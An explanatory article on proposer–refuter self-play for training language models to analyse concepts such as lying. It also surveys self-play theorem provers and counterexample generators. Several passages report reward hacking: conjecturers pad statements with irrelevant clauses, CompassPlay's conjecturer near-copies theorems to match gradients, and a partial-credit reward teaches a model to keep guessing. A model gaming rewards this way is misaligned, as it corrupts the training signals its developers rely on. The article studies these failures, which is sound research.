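# Proposer–refuter self-play as a way to train conceptual reasoning

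## What is proposer–refuter self-play?

Proposer–refuter self-play is a proposed method for training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to reason about concepts such as lying, knowledge or justice. One model, the proposer, states a definition or a general principle. Another, the refuter, looks for a counterexample. An adjudicator (a person, a panel, a further model or a program) decides whether the counterexample succeeds, and both models learn from the outcome. If it succeeds, the proposer revises its definition or principle and the refuter tries again.

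### The game, played on lying

Suppose the proposer opens with "to lie is to say something false". The refuter answers with a case of an honest mistake. George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. He believes it, but it turns out to be false. This fits the proposer's definition, yet few people would say George lied.

So the proposer revises the definition: to lie is to say something you believe to be false. Under this definition, George didn't lie. The refuter then brings up an actor on stage, who says things he believes to be false but isn't lying. The proposer adds that the speaker must intend to deceive. This is close to the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the source of these cases: to lie is to make a statement to another person that you believe to be false, with the intention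 that they believe it.

The refuter's next case is a bald-faced lie, one that nobody is meant to believe. A student has cheated in an exam, and the dean knows it but punishes cheats only if they confess. The student denies cheating, without intending the dean to believe him. The philosopher Thomas Carson, who devised the case, holds that the student is lying. If he is right, the case refutes the definition, which requires an intention to deceive. Other philosophers reply that the student does intend to deceive, or that a denial everybody knows is false is not an assertion and so cannot be a lie. Whether the refuter wins therefore depends on who judges the exchange.

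If the adjudicator sides with Carson, the proposer cannot just delete the clause about deceiving, because the actor would then count as a liar again. Carson replaces that clause with a requirement that the speaker guarantee the statement. Roughly, you lie if you say something false that you do not believe, in a setting where saying it vouches for its truth. Actors do not vouch for their lines, so they are not lying. But a speaker can hardly vouch for a statement to a listener who already knows it is false. On that reading, the student is not lying by Carson's definition either, so the repair may fail on the case that prompted it. The encyclopedia entry lists more than fifteen candidate definitions and reports that none is universally accepted.

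### Definitions, principles and counterexamples

Philosophers call this activity conceptual analysis. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models play a version of it, and they describe an analysis as a proposal of necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if nothing falls under the concept without meeting it. A set of conditions is sufficient if whatever meets all of them falls under the concept. Write $C(x)$ for "the concept applies to case $x$" and $D(x)$ for "case $x$ meets the definition". The proposer then claims that $C(x)$ and $D(x)$ agree for every possible $x$, and the refuter needs a single $x$ on which they come apart:

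- $D(x)$ holds and $C(x)$ does not. The definition is too broad, as with the honest mistake and the actor.
- $C(x)$ holds and $D(x)$ does not. The definition is too narrow, as with the student, if Carson is right.

A definition can be both too broad and too narrow. "Saying something false" wrongly includes George, and it arguably excludes the prisoner in Sartre's story *The Wall*, who tries to mislead his interrogators about where a comrade is hiding but accidentally names the right place.

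The method is at least as old as Plato. In the first book of the *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what one owes. Socrates asks about a man who lends you his weapon while sane and wants it back after going mad. Returning it would repay the debt but would not be just, so the definition is too broad. Drucker and Mahowald report that graduate students in philosophy still play it as a game to pass the time. Players need not believe that every concept has a perfect definition. Wittgenstein doubted that "game" has one, and Drucker and Mahowald disagree with each other about how far such definitions exist. They assume only that people agree enough about which cases a concept covers for some definitions to fit better than others.

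Moral principles can be tested the same way. Suppose the proposer says "never lie", and the refuter describes a would-be murderer who threatens to kill you unless you tell him where his intended victim has gone. If lying to him is right, the principle is false. The proposer might add an exception for saving a life, or keep the principle and change the definition of lying. The philosopher Alan Donagan, for example, counts only freely made statements as lies, so on his account a person under threat does not lie. Critics find this too convenient, since it certainly seems possible to lie to a murderer.

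A proposer could also reject the verdict, as Kant and other absolutists did, and maintain that lying to the murderer is wrong. This is a respectable move. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes philosophers as giving intuitions about cases substantial but finite weight, and sometimes discarding the intuition to keep the principle. A counterexample therefore counts against a principle without always defeating it, which makes the game harder to score than its simple logical form suggests.

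### How a model learns from play

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Sampling one token after another produces text such as an essay, a proof or a counterexample. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make its average reward high, where the reward is a number that scores what the model produced. *rSIM* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, uses the standard notation. The state $s$ is the text so far, the action $a$ is the next token, and the policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the model itself, with weights $\theta$, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

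A small example shows the mechanism. A refuter writes eight attempts at a counterexample to the same definition, and the adjudicator accepts two. Accepted attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0. One way to turn these scores into a training signal is to compare each attempt with the average of the others, as De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, did when they trained a model on moral arguments:

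$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts, in this case eight. An accepted attempt gets $1 - 1/7$, about 0.86, and a rejected one gets $0 - 2/7$, about −0.29. The training step then makes the tokens of accepted attempts more probable and those of rejected attempts less probable. The rewards depend only on the adjudicator's decisions, so if the adjudicator accepts a bad counterexample, the refuter learns to write more like it.

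Self-play is training in which a model's tasks or opponents come from copies of itself, or from models trained alongside it. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on self-play for language models, traces the idea back to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, and through later systems for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Self-play is attractive because the opponent improves as the player does. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba and colleagues, 2025) adds a reason specific to language models. It argues that tasks written by people are limited in number and difficulty, so a model that can set its own tasks need not stop where the human ones run out. In its method, a single model alternates between writing instructions and answering them, and each update of the weights combines training from both roles. No rules settle whether a definition of lying is correct, as they settle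 who won a game of backgammon, and no program can check it, as one can check every proof in theorem proving.

### Playing the game and training on it

Drucker and Mahowald gave existing models written instructions for playing the game but did not train them on it. One instance of a model wrote a counterexample to a definition, another instance repaired the definition, and the two steps repeated. They call the whole sequence that grows out of one opening definition a "chain", and they call the arrangement "self-play" when the same model fills both roles. It is not self-play in the machine-learning sense, because the model received no reward and did not change during a chain. Experiments of this kind measure how well models play before they are trained on the game.

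A developer could instead train one role and freeze the other. Rewarding only the refuter might produce a useful critic, but a refuter that always faces the same frozen proposer may learn little beyond that proposer's habits. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in mathematics. They used known correct answers to train a critic to convince a language model acting as judge, and the critic learned slowly.

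Their main experiment trained both roles together, as the full proposal calls for. A single model played "Alice", who solves a mathematics problem, and "Bob", who criticises her solution. A weaker, frozen judge model voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward $r$ was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was $1 - r$. Roughly half of each batch of training examples trained the model as Alice and half as Bob. Replacing the solution with a definition and the criticism with a counterexample would make this very nearly proposer–refuter self-play. The differences are that a mathematics problem has a right answer, which the researchers could later compare with the judge's votes, and that Alice never had to repair anything.

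### Why anyone would want this

The rapid recent gains in machine reasoning came mostly in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) use the term "conceptual questions" for those that have no accessible ground truth and no agreed method of resolution, but on which people can make progress by considering arguments. Most of philosophy consists of such questions. Nobody can train a model on the correct answers to ethical questions, for example, because nobody has a list of them.

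Some evidence suggests that skill in checkable subjects does not automatically carry over to conceptual reasoning. Cooper and colleagues asked models to rate critiques of philosophical positions and compared the ratings with those of human experts. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's error score improved slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's worsened from 0.098 to 0.112, and these changes are small relative to the statistical uncertainty. Their best guess is that developers had trained this long-form reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the benefit did not spread to conceptual questions. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well behave differently.

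The game may get around the lack of known answers, because it seems easier to check a refutation than to establish a claim. Confirming a definition of lying would require surveying every possible utterance, whereas checking a counterexample requires looking at only one. Cooper and colleagues defend the broader claim that, on philosophical questions, arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions. Utilitarianism, for example, is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for overall welfare. People who disagree about whether it is true can still agree that trolley cases, in which sacrificing one person would save several, are a serious objection to it. They can also agree that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare loses nearly all its relevance once the utilitarian restricts the theory to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues admit that they have no good theoretical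 justification for their claim. Their evidence is that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important.

I find no reason to doubt the logical half of this, that one case is enough to sink a universal claim.

The practical half is less certain. A definition that has survived many attacks may have faced only weak refuters, and a single case is easy to check only when people agree about it. The bald-faced lie, for example, is about as hard to judge as the definition of lying it threatens.

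Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also cares about conceptual reasoning because capable AI systems will have to apply concepts such as honesty and manipulation in situations that no human has faced. Philosophers practise this by testing definitions on strange cases. He hopes to make use of the fact that people can often assess philosophical reasoning they could not have produced. He concedes that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other conceptual work, because there are no real-world results to check it against. One commenter on the essay doubts that existing tools can solve the problem of human feedback that is slow, expensive and without trustworthy grounding.

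### Whether anyone has done it

A brief search of preprints and the web, up to October 2026, found no published experiment that uses this game to train a model's weights on philosophical concepts. The search was not exhaustive, and AI companies do not publish everything they try. As far as is publicly known, the design is a proposal, and the evidence for and against it comes from related work.

Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues describe one similar method in *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*. They used a form of self-play to train a language model, DebateGPT, to simulate better and better debates. An algorithm scored the parties to each debate using methods for measuring the authority of nodes in a network. Unlike proposer–refuter self-play, the debates were open-ended, with no definition to repair and no requirement to produce a counterexample.

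The closest experiment to proposer–refuter self-play that has trained a model is by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They took 156 moral dilemmas from classic literature and had a small model argue each one from an assigned ethical standpoint, such as Kant's or the utilitarian's. The model wrote eight arguments at a time, judged them in pairs, and was rewarded for the ones it preferred. Training made its verdicts on ambiguous moral scenarios more consistent, with swapping the order of the options changing the verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy fell slightly, from 56.5% to 53.4%, on a test that asks for the moral of a fable, where there is a right answer. The experiment had no refuter, so it doesn't show whether an opponent looking for cases that an argument gets wrong would have prevented this drop.

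## How does self-play work where a machine can check the answers?

In formal mathematics a program can check whether a proof is correct, so self-play needs no person or model to judge the proofs. Most of the experiments below use Lean, a proof assistant. Lean accepts a proof written in its language only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier theorems. A model can write millions of attempted proofs, and researchers can discard the wrong ones without reading them.

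### The Self-play Theorem Prover

A common way to train a model on Lean proofs is expert iteration. The model attempts many theorems, Lean rejects the incorrect proofs, and the model trains on the rest and then tries again. Dong and Ma (2025) point out in *STP* that progress soon stalls. Once the model has proved the theorems within its reach, nearly every attempt at the others fails, and it has hardly any new proofs to learn from.

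Their Self-play Theorem Prover, or STP, has the model write extra theorems for itself. The model plays two roles, a conjecturer and a prover, and each round goes like this:

1. The conjecturer takes a theorem that the prover has already proved and writes a new statement related to it.
2. The prover makes several attempts at each new statement. It also keeps trying the original training theorems, as *Bourbaki* (2025), a later paper on theorem proving, explains.
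3. Lean checks every attempt.
4. The prover trains on the correct proofs. The conjecturer trains on those of its statements that the prover could barely prove.

As the prover improves, statements it could once barely prove become easy. The conjecturer no longer gets credit for these, which pushes it towards harder ones. False statements do little damage beyond wasting the prover's computing time, because Lean never accepts a proof of one.

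STP generated 51.3 billion tokens during its training in Lean. It proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of formal problems, compared with 13.1% for the best earlier result from expert iteration. With 3,200 attempts at each problem, it proved 65.0% of the miniF2F test problems, which come from high-school competitions, and 23.9% of the ProofNet test problems. It proved 8 of the 644 problems in PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems. These were the best results at the time for models that write a whole proof in one go.

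They have since been surpassed. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a set of hard problems, using STP's prover as a first filter to remove the easy ones. They then ran STP's training method on the final set, and their own method overtook it after about a million attempted proofs. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, note that systems built on language models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

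STP started from a model already trained on a great deal of mathematics. An earlier system, Minimo, learned from scratch, given only the axioms of a mathematical domain (Poesia et al., *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, 2024). Its conjecturer writes statements under constraints that keep them well formed, and its prover learns to guide a search through possible proof steps.

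### Hard conjectures that teach nothing

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. A conjecturer rewarded for difficulty can therefore earn its reward by adding clutter. For example, the statement "for every whole number $n$, either $n^2+n$ is even, or $n$ is divisible by 7, or $n^3$ ends in a 4" is true simply because $n^2+n$ is always even. The other two clauses are irrelevant, but they give the prover more ways to go wrong, so a simple fact can appear to be a hard problem.

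Real conjecturers behave like this. Chen and Li report that Minimo's drifted towards longer and more complicated statements rather than deeper ones, and that Dong and Ma had to add filters to STP to remove inelegant conjectures. *LeanConjecturer* (2025), a paper on generating conjectures automatically, reports that STP's conjectures also clustered around a few topics, even when the theorems they started from were varied.

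Bailey and colleagues studied the problem by running self-play for much longer than usual, with more than 230 passes over the same 3,323 target problems. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), uses three copies of one model as the prover, the conjecturer and the Guide. For each target that the prover has not yet solved, the conjecturer writes a simpler problem meant to help with it. The Guide scores the quality of each new problem, and the prover makes eight attempts at every target and every new problem.

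The conjecturer's reward multiplies difficulty by quality. If the prover succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, the difficulty part is $1-s$. It drops to zero if the prover never succeeds, or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of its batch. The Guide rates a problem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and gives 1 for redundancy if the problem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 if not. Its overall score is

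$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\bigr),$$

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. Suppose the prover solves a new problem in two of eight attempts, and the Guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. The difficulty part is 0.75, the Guide's score is $4+1+1=6$, and the reward is 4.5 before rescaling. If the conjecturer had buried the same idea among several unrelated alternatives, it would have earned nothing.

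Bailey and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. Without the Guide, the share of the conjecturer's problems whose conclusions joined clauses with "or" rose from below 10%, the normal rate among the targets, to over 80%. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The prover was solving more of the invented problems than before, but it made less progress on the targets.

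Removing the Guide hurt the final result surprisingly little, though. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate what share of the targets each version would eventually solve, and got 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so this 1.6-point gap is only slightly larger than the noise, although the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training. Showing the conjecturer the unsolved targets mattered far more. When it had neither the targets nor the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. Freezing the conjecturer also worked less well than training it without a Guide, because the prover soon mastered everything a fixed conjecturer could produce.

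The complete method's estimated final solve rate was 7% higher than that of reinforcement learning alone. It also solved almost a tenth of the 1,346 problems that reinforcement learning never solved, though it had twice as many attempts. Its 7-billion-weight prover eventually solved more targets than a 671-billion-weight model from the same family. The comparison is uneven, because the small model had trained on those problems for millions of attempts and the large one had four tries at each.

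A badly trained prover can also stall self-play. When the prover was trained with one popular reinforcement-learning method, its answers lost their variety, and it came to solve each problem either every time or never. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the prover only on correct proofs of problems that it solved in at most half its attempts.

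The Guide's standards came from the researchers, who ran a long trial, read the problems it produced, and wrote instructions for the Guide to mark down problems with the flaws they had found. They then kept the Guide fixed, but they expect that the hardest problems would need one that learns.

### Rewarding a conjecture for what it teaches

Two conjectures can be equally difficult and still differ in how much a prover learns from them. *CompassPlay* (2026) drops the difficulty score and estimates the benefit of training on each conjecture.

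The estimate uses gradients. Training on a proof shifts the prover's weights in a particular direction, and the gradient $g$ describes that direction. Let $L_{\text{ref}}(\theta)$ measure how poorly a prover with weights $\theta$ predicts a set of reference solutions, and let $g_{\text{ref}}$ be the gradient for those solutions. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the new conjecture then improves the reference score by about

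$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx \eta\,\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle .$$

The right-hand side is large when the two gradients point the same way, which means that practicing on the conjecture also helps the prover with the reference problems. But it can also be large just because $g$ is long, so CompassPlay uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. As before, only conjectures that the prover solves in some but not all of its attempts qualify.

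The Lean experiment used the 3,323 targets from SGS. The conjecturer started from a theorem the prover had already proved, with that theorem's proof as the reference. It soon learned that the best way to match a theorem's gradient was to restate the theorem with different names. By round 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near-copies of their starting points. Under an ordinary difficulty reward, the share of near-copies had fallen below 1% by round 40.

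The remedy was to multiply the reward by $1-J$, where $J$ measures how much wording the two statements share. Copying then almost disappeared. The corrected version solved as many targets in 93 rounds as the difficulty reward had in 150, using 40% less computing time. By round 150 it had solved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward, so its advantage was mostly speed. Each method was run only once.

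A parallel experiment in programming avoided the copying problem because the conjecturer never saw the reference problems. Over three runs, CompassPlay beat a difficulty reward by 1.5 percentage points on programming tests and 2.7 on mathematics tests.

### Growth without diversity

Chen and Li prove a result about when self-play of this kind should keep working. They model all theorems as points in an infinite network. A line joins two theorems if they are about equally hard for every prover under consideration, meaning that each prover's success rates on the two differ by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. The conjecturer moves at random from theorems the prover has learned to their neighbours, and the prover trains on the theorems the conjecturer finds.

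The key assumption is that the network has no bottlenecks. Take any finite set of theorems $A$. Let $|\partial A|$ be the number of lines that lead out of it, and let $\deg(A)$ be the total obtained by counting the lines at each theorem in $A$ and adding up. In the simplest version, there must be one number $\kappa$ such that, for every such set,

$$\kappa \cdot |\partial A| \ge \deg(A).$$

This condition requires a fair proportion of the connections to lead to something new, however much the prover knows. A network in which theorems form a single long row doesn't meet it. In a stretch of 1,000 theorems, the neighbour counts add up to 2,000 but only two connections lead out, so $\kappa$ would have to be at least 1,000, and longer stretches would need still larger values. A branching network with no loops, in which every theorem has three neighbours, does meet the condition. For a connected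 set of $n$ theorems there, the neighbour counts add up to $3n$ and $n+2$ connections lead out, so $\kappa = 3$ is always enough.

If the assumption holds, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The known set always has a large border, and theorems across the border differ only slightly in difficulty, so each round adds a roughly constant proportion. At 10% a round, for example, 100 theorems would become about 260 after ten rounds and 1.4 million after a hundred.

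The result also requires that the conjecturer can find a theorem's neighbours efficiently, and that a prover trained on a sample of theorems does well on others from the same source. It assumes without proof that real mathematics is connected in the right way.

Even if every assumption holds, exponential growth may not be very useful. A prover could learn a million increasingly complicated sums without learning any new ideas. The theorem is therefore compatible with the stagnation that Bailey and colleagues saw, since the number of provable statements can grow while the targets stay unsolved.

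Chen and Li instead propose counting the theorems within a few steps of what a prover knows. They compare two provers that each know six theorems. The one whose theorems are spread over two clusters has more new theorems within reach than the one whose theorems all come from a single cluster. They design a conjecturer that favours neighbours leading to different parts of the network. This is a mathematical counterpart to the Guide, but it rewards variety, and a varied collection of theorems could still be dull.

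### An opponent that chooses the evidence

The conjecturers described so far all help the prover. In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026), Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues at Cambridge gave the conjecturer an opponent. They tested the system on an episode in the history of mathematics that the philosopher Imre Lakatos used to show how mathematicians respond to counterexamples.

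In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that every polyhedron satisfies $V - E + F = 2$, where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$. A solid shaped like a picture frame is a counterexample, because its hole makes the total 0. The repaired formula for ordinary polyhedra is $V - E + F = 2 - 2g$, where $g$ is the number of holes.

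Mathematicians now call $V - E + F$ the Euler characteristic, written $\chi$. They explain its value with homology, a branch of algebra that describes holes precisely with computable numbers. For a surface, $b_0$ is the number of separate pieces and $b_1$ is, in ordinary cases, twice the number of holes. For a surface in one piece, $b_2$ is 1 if the surface is orientable, as a sphere is, and 0 if it is not. The Euler characteristic equals $b_0 - b_1 + b_2$, which gives $1 - 0 + 1 = 2$ for a sphere and $1 - 2 + 1 = 0$ for a doughnut.

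Aggarwal and colleagues wanted to see whether a program could find both descriptions of $\chi$ and connect them without being given either one. The data were tables recording how the corners, edges and triangles of many surfaces fit together. The program could use basic arithmetic and logic, along with standard quantities from linear algebra such as the rank of a table.

A conjecturing agent controls a program that searches for formulas that fit the data. It is a small system that ran on a laptop, and no language model writes the conjectures. Its opponent, the skeptical agent, decides how much weight $\lambda_i$ each surface carries. A conjecture $c$ scores

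$$W(c) = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i\, c(d_i)}{\sum_i \lambda_i},$$

where $c(d_i)$ is 1 if the conjecture is true of surface $i$ and 0 if it is false. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of spheres and doughnuts, and the skeptic gives the doughnuts no weight. "$V - E + F = 2$" then gets a perfect score. If the skeptic gives the doughnuts full weight, the score falls to one half and the conjecturing agent has to look for something else.

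Each game lasts up to 50 steps. It ends early if the conjecturing agent produces a statement that passes some basic checks and that an automatic prover can prove. The conjecturing agent then receives its largest reward and the skeptic an equally large penalty. The conjecturing agent also receives a small reward for longer statements, so the game isn't strictly zero-sum.

The researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table shows results for spheres and doughnuts, with 95% intervals in the last column.

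| Version | Statements using $\chi$ | Statements using $b_1$ | Proven statements using either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.47% | 5.67% | 12.72% (9.83–16.83) |
| Full system with random noise in the proof score | 1.15% | 1.99% | 7.84% (1.85–16.22) |
| No reward for provable statements | 2.44% | 3.24% | 7.02% (5.23–8.86) |
| No skeptic | 2.39% | 4.63% | 5.90% (3.52–8.87) |
| Formula search alone, without training | 0% | 0% | 0% |

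The target concepts appeared in 12.72% of the proven statements with the skeptic and 5.90% without it. The skeptic barely changed how often $\chi$ appeared overall (2.47% with it, 2.39% without), but it got the concepts into statements that the system could prove. The intervals come from only fifteen games per version, but those for the full system and the version without a skeptic do not overlap.

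The full system was also the only version to connect the two descriptions of $\chi$ on these data. In effect, it proved that if a surface has $b_0 = 1$, $b_1 = 0$ and $b_2 = 1$, then $V - E + F$ is not 0. This is weaker than Euler's formula, which gives the value as 2. On data that included surfaces in several pieces, the system proved that if $V - E + F = b_2$, then $b_0 = b_1$. Calling this "rediscovering homology" is generous, because the researchers had already put the surfaces into the algebraic form that mathematicians once had to invent. They acknowledge that their experiments could not fully control for this head start.

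Another statement the system proved assumed both $b_1 = 0$ and $b_1 = 2$. No surface satisfies both, and any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so the theorem was worthless even though its proof was valid.

The skeptic is the closest these systems have to a refuter, but its job is much easier. It can only point to surfaces the researchers have already supplied, and simple arithmetic shows whether a conjecture holds for each one. A refuter of definitions has to invent cases such as the actor or the cheating student, and then someone has to judge whether the person described is lying.

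### Training a model to write counterexamples

Other researchers have trained models to produce the counterexample itself. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made practice problems by deleting an assumption from proven theorems. For instance, deleting "greater than 2" from "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" leaves "every prime number is odd", and the model has to find the counterexample, 2. It must also write a Lean proof that a counterexample exists.

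The method produced about 575,000 candidate problems, though some had no solution because the deleted assumption was not needed. Since correct answers were rare, the model earned partial credit for proving that the deleted assumption can fail, as it must in any counterexample. The trained model's success rate on a single attempt was 47% to 74% higher, in relative terms, than the strongest existing model's.

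A model trained only on false statements can stop recognising true ones. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) found this in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* when they trained a small model to imitate correct counterexamples. Before training, the model recognised only 27% of a set of true theorems as true, mostly because it often ran out of space before reaching an answer. After training, it recognised none of them under the same instructions and offered "counterexamples" to true theorems.

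Reinforcement learning repaired the damage, but how well depended on the reward. One version rewarded the model only if its candidate made the conclusion false, while another also gave partial credit for meeting the theorem's remaining assumptions. With either reward, the model disproved about half of the false statements in the test, up from 30% before any training. But the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward recognised 65% of true theorems, against 34% for the one trained with partial credit. Partial credit rewards a failed guess more than saying there is no counterexample, so the model learns to keep guessing. A refuter trained only on faulty definitions, or given some reward for every plausible attempt, could easily learn to do the same.

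Another language model wrote the checkers in this experiment, a short Python program for each problem. One of the researchers examined 177 of the checkers' decisions and agreed with 97.7% of them. Even a mechanical checker can contain mistakes, but people can inspect the program and correct it.

### From theorems to definitions

STP's two roles cooperate, whereas a proposer and a refuter compete. STP's conjecturer earns nothing for a statement that the prover can never prove, so training pushes it towards statements the prover can sometimes prove. A refuter that earns a point for every successful counterexample has no similar incentive to stay within the proposer's range. If it always wins, all of the proposer's attempts receive the same score, and the proposer learns nothing under the training rule in the previous section, which compares each attempt with the average of the others. SGS had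 the same difficulty when its prover began solving each problem either always or never.

Mistakes also do more harm when no program can check the answers. In STP, a false conjecture wastes some computing time but has no further effect, because Lean accepts no proof of it. With verdicts about lying, a wrongly accepted counterexample leads the proposer to change a definition that needed no repair, and later rounds start from the damaged version.

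Bailey and colleagues are hopeful that self-play can extend to subjects without a perfect checker. They observe that people often learn from problems they set themselves, even though they check their own solutions imperfectly. This hope is reasonable, but all their experiments relied on Lean. Research on self-play with unreliable answer keys, covered in a later section, tests the idea more directly.

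Even in mathematics, an adjudicator has to judge both whether a solution is right and whether the problem is worth solving. SGS can leave the second judgment to a language model, the Guide, because Lean makes the first separately. If the Guide misjudges which problems are worth solving, the prover may train on useless problems, but it never learns a false theorem. In the game of definitions, a judge model would have to make both judgments, and it would be hard to tell its errors about what is worthwhile from its errors about what is correct.

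A proposer and refuter could show poor taste in similar ways. The proposer might answer every counterexample by adding another exception, until its definition of lying resembled one of the conjecturer's long strings of "or". The refuter might submit the same case repeatedly with new names, replacing George and Hillary with a general and his minister. CompassPlay could catch renamed theorems by comparing their wording, because formal statements leave little room for paraphrase, but the same method could miss a repeated counterexample about an honest mistake if almost every word of the story had changed.

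## How would the game be set up and rewarded for definitions?

A training game needs rules for who moves when, what each player sees and how each move is rewarded. Drucker and Mahowald's instructions to untrained models cover the moves but not the rewards.

In their experiment, a philosopher wrote the first definition in each chain. The refuter was given the concept's name and the current definition, and had to describe a concrete, realistic case that the definition would misclassify. The proposer then received the case and revised the definition. It was told not to switch to a different concept, trivialise the definition or merely list exceptions. The proposer revised the definition after every case, whether the case was good or bad, because the cases were evaluated only afterwards. In training, each case should be evaluated before the proposer responds, so that it revises a definition only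 when the case refutes it.

### One episode, step by step

Let $D_t$ be the definition in round $t$ and $c_t$ the refuter's case. Let $J(D,c)$ be 1 if case $c$ refutes definition $D$, meaning that the definition and the correct verdict disagree about $c$, and 0 otherwise. How anyone decides $J$ is a large question of its own, so assume for now that the adjudicator gets it right. An episode could then run like this:

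1. The proposer writes a definition $D_0$ of a given concept, or a person supplies one. An archive of cases, $K$, starts empty.
2. The refuter reads the concept's name, the definition $D_t$ and the archive. It writes a case $c_t$ and states whether the definition is too broad or too narrow there.
3. The proposer may object to the case in a short reply.
4. The adjudicator reads all of this and decides $J(D_t, c_t)$. The case enters the archive with its verdict, unless it is too unclear to judge.
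5. If $J = 0$, the definition stands. If $J = 1$, the proposer writes a repair $D_{t+1}$ or gives up.
6. The adjudicator checks the repair against the archive. If it fails on an old case, the proposer gets a limited number of further tries.
7. Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the proposer gives up, the refuter fails several times in a row, or the rounds run out.
8. Both players receive their rewards, and training adjusts their weights.

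The four labels that Drucker and Mahowald's evaluators chose among would also work in step 4. A case gets $J = 1$ if it shows that the definition is too broad or too narrow, and $J = 0$ if the definition already handles it correctly or if the case is confusing, unrealistic or irrelevant.

Some of their chains were memoryless, while in others each step had access to all the earlier cases and repairs. For training, the cases are worth keeping, including those that failed, because a repair can bring back an old flaw. For example, deleting the clause about deceiving makes the definition count the actor as a liar again. A case that fails to refute one definition may also refute the next. But a mistaken verdict stays in the archive too and distorts every later definition, so the proposer would need some way to appeal.

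One model can play both roles. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, a special prompt makes the model write instructions as a "challenger", and the same model then answers them as the "solver". The challenger gets a higher reward when the solver's average score is low, and a coefficient sets how much the challenger's part counts in training. This takes less memory than training two models, but when the task is to define a concept, both roles will overlook the same cases. For example, if the model never comes up with bald-faced lies when it proposes a definition of lying, it won't raise them as a counterexample when it acts as refuter.

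### How the proposer can reply

The moves available to the proposer were described before language models existed. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) classified the ways mathematicians had answered counterexamples to Euler's formula, $V - E + F = 2$, and wrote the work as a conversation between a teacher and pupils. *Trial and error mathematics* (2018) describes a computer model that treats such conversations as a formal game between a Proponent and an Opponent, who can swap roles. In the paper's own systems, which are simpler, the Proponent always proposes and the Opponent always attacks, as in proposer–refuter self-play.

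The table applies Lakatos's replies to the actor on stage, a counterexample to the definition "to lie is to say something you believe to be false".

| Reply | Lakatos's name for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Give up the definition | Surrender | Start again from another idea, such as betraying trust |
| Deny that the case is genuine | Monster-barring | "The actor *is* lying. It's just a lie that nobody minds." |
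| Add an exception | Exception-barring | "... unless you are on stage" |
| Reinterpret a term | Monster-adjustment | "To 'say' something means to assert it, and actors only recite." |
| Build the lesson into the definition | Lemma-incorporation | "... in a setting where saying it vouches for its truth" |

Monster-barring gets its name from a pupil who calls every awkward solid a monster and redefines "polyhedron" to exclude it. Real mathematicians did this too. Jonquières excluded the picture frame by requiring that, through any point in space, there be a plane whose cross-section with the polyhedron is a single piece. Lakatos points out that this definition is too narrow, because it also excludes some dented solids that have no hole. *Mathematical Monsters* (2019) compares the method to the "no true Scotsman" move, in which a speaker defends a claim about Scotsmen by saying that any exceptions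 are not true Scotsmen. In the game, the proposer must be free to object to a case, because refuters do produce bad ones. But the adjudicator must make the final decision, because otherwise the proposer could reject every attack.

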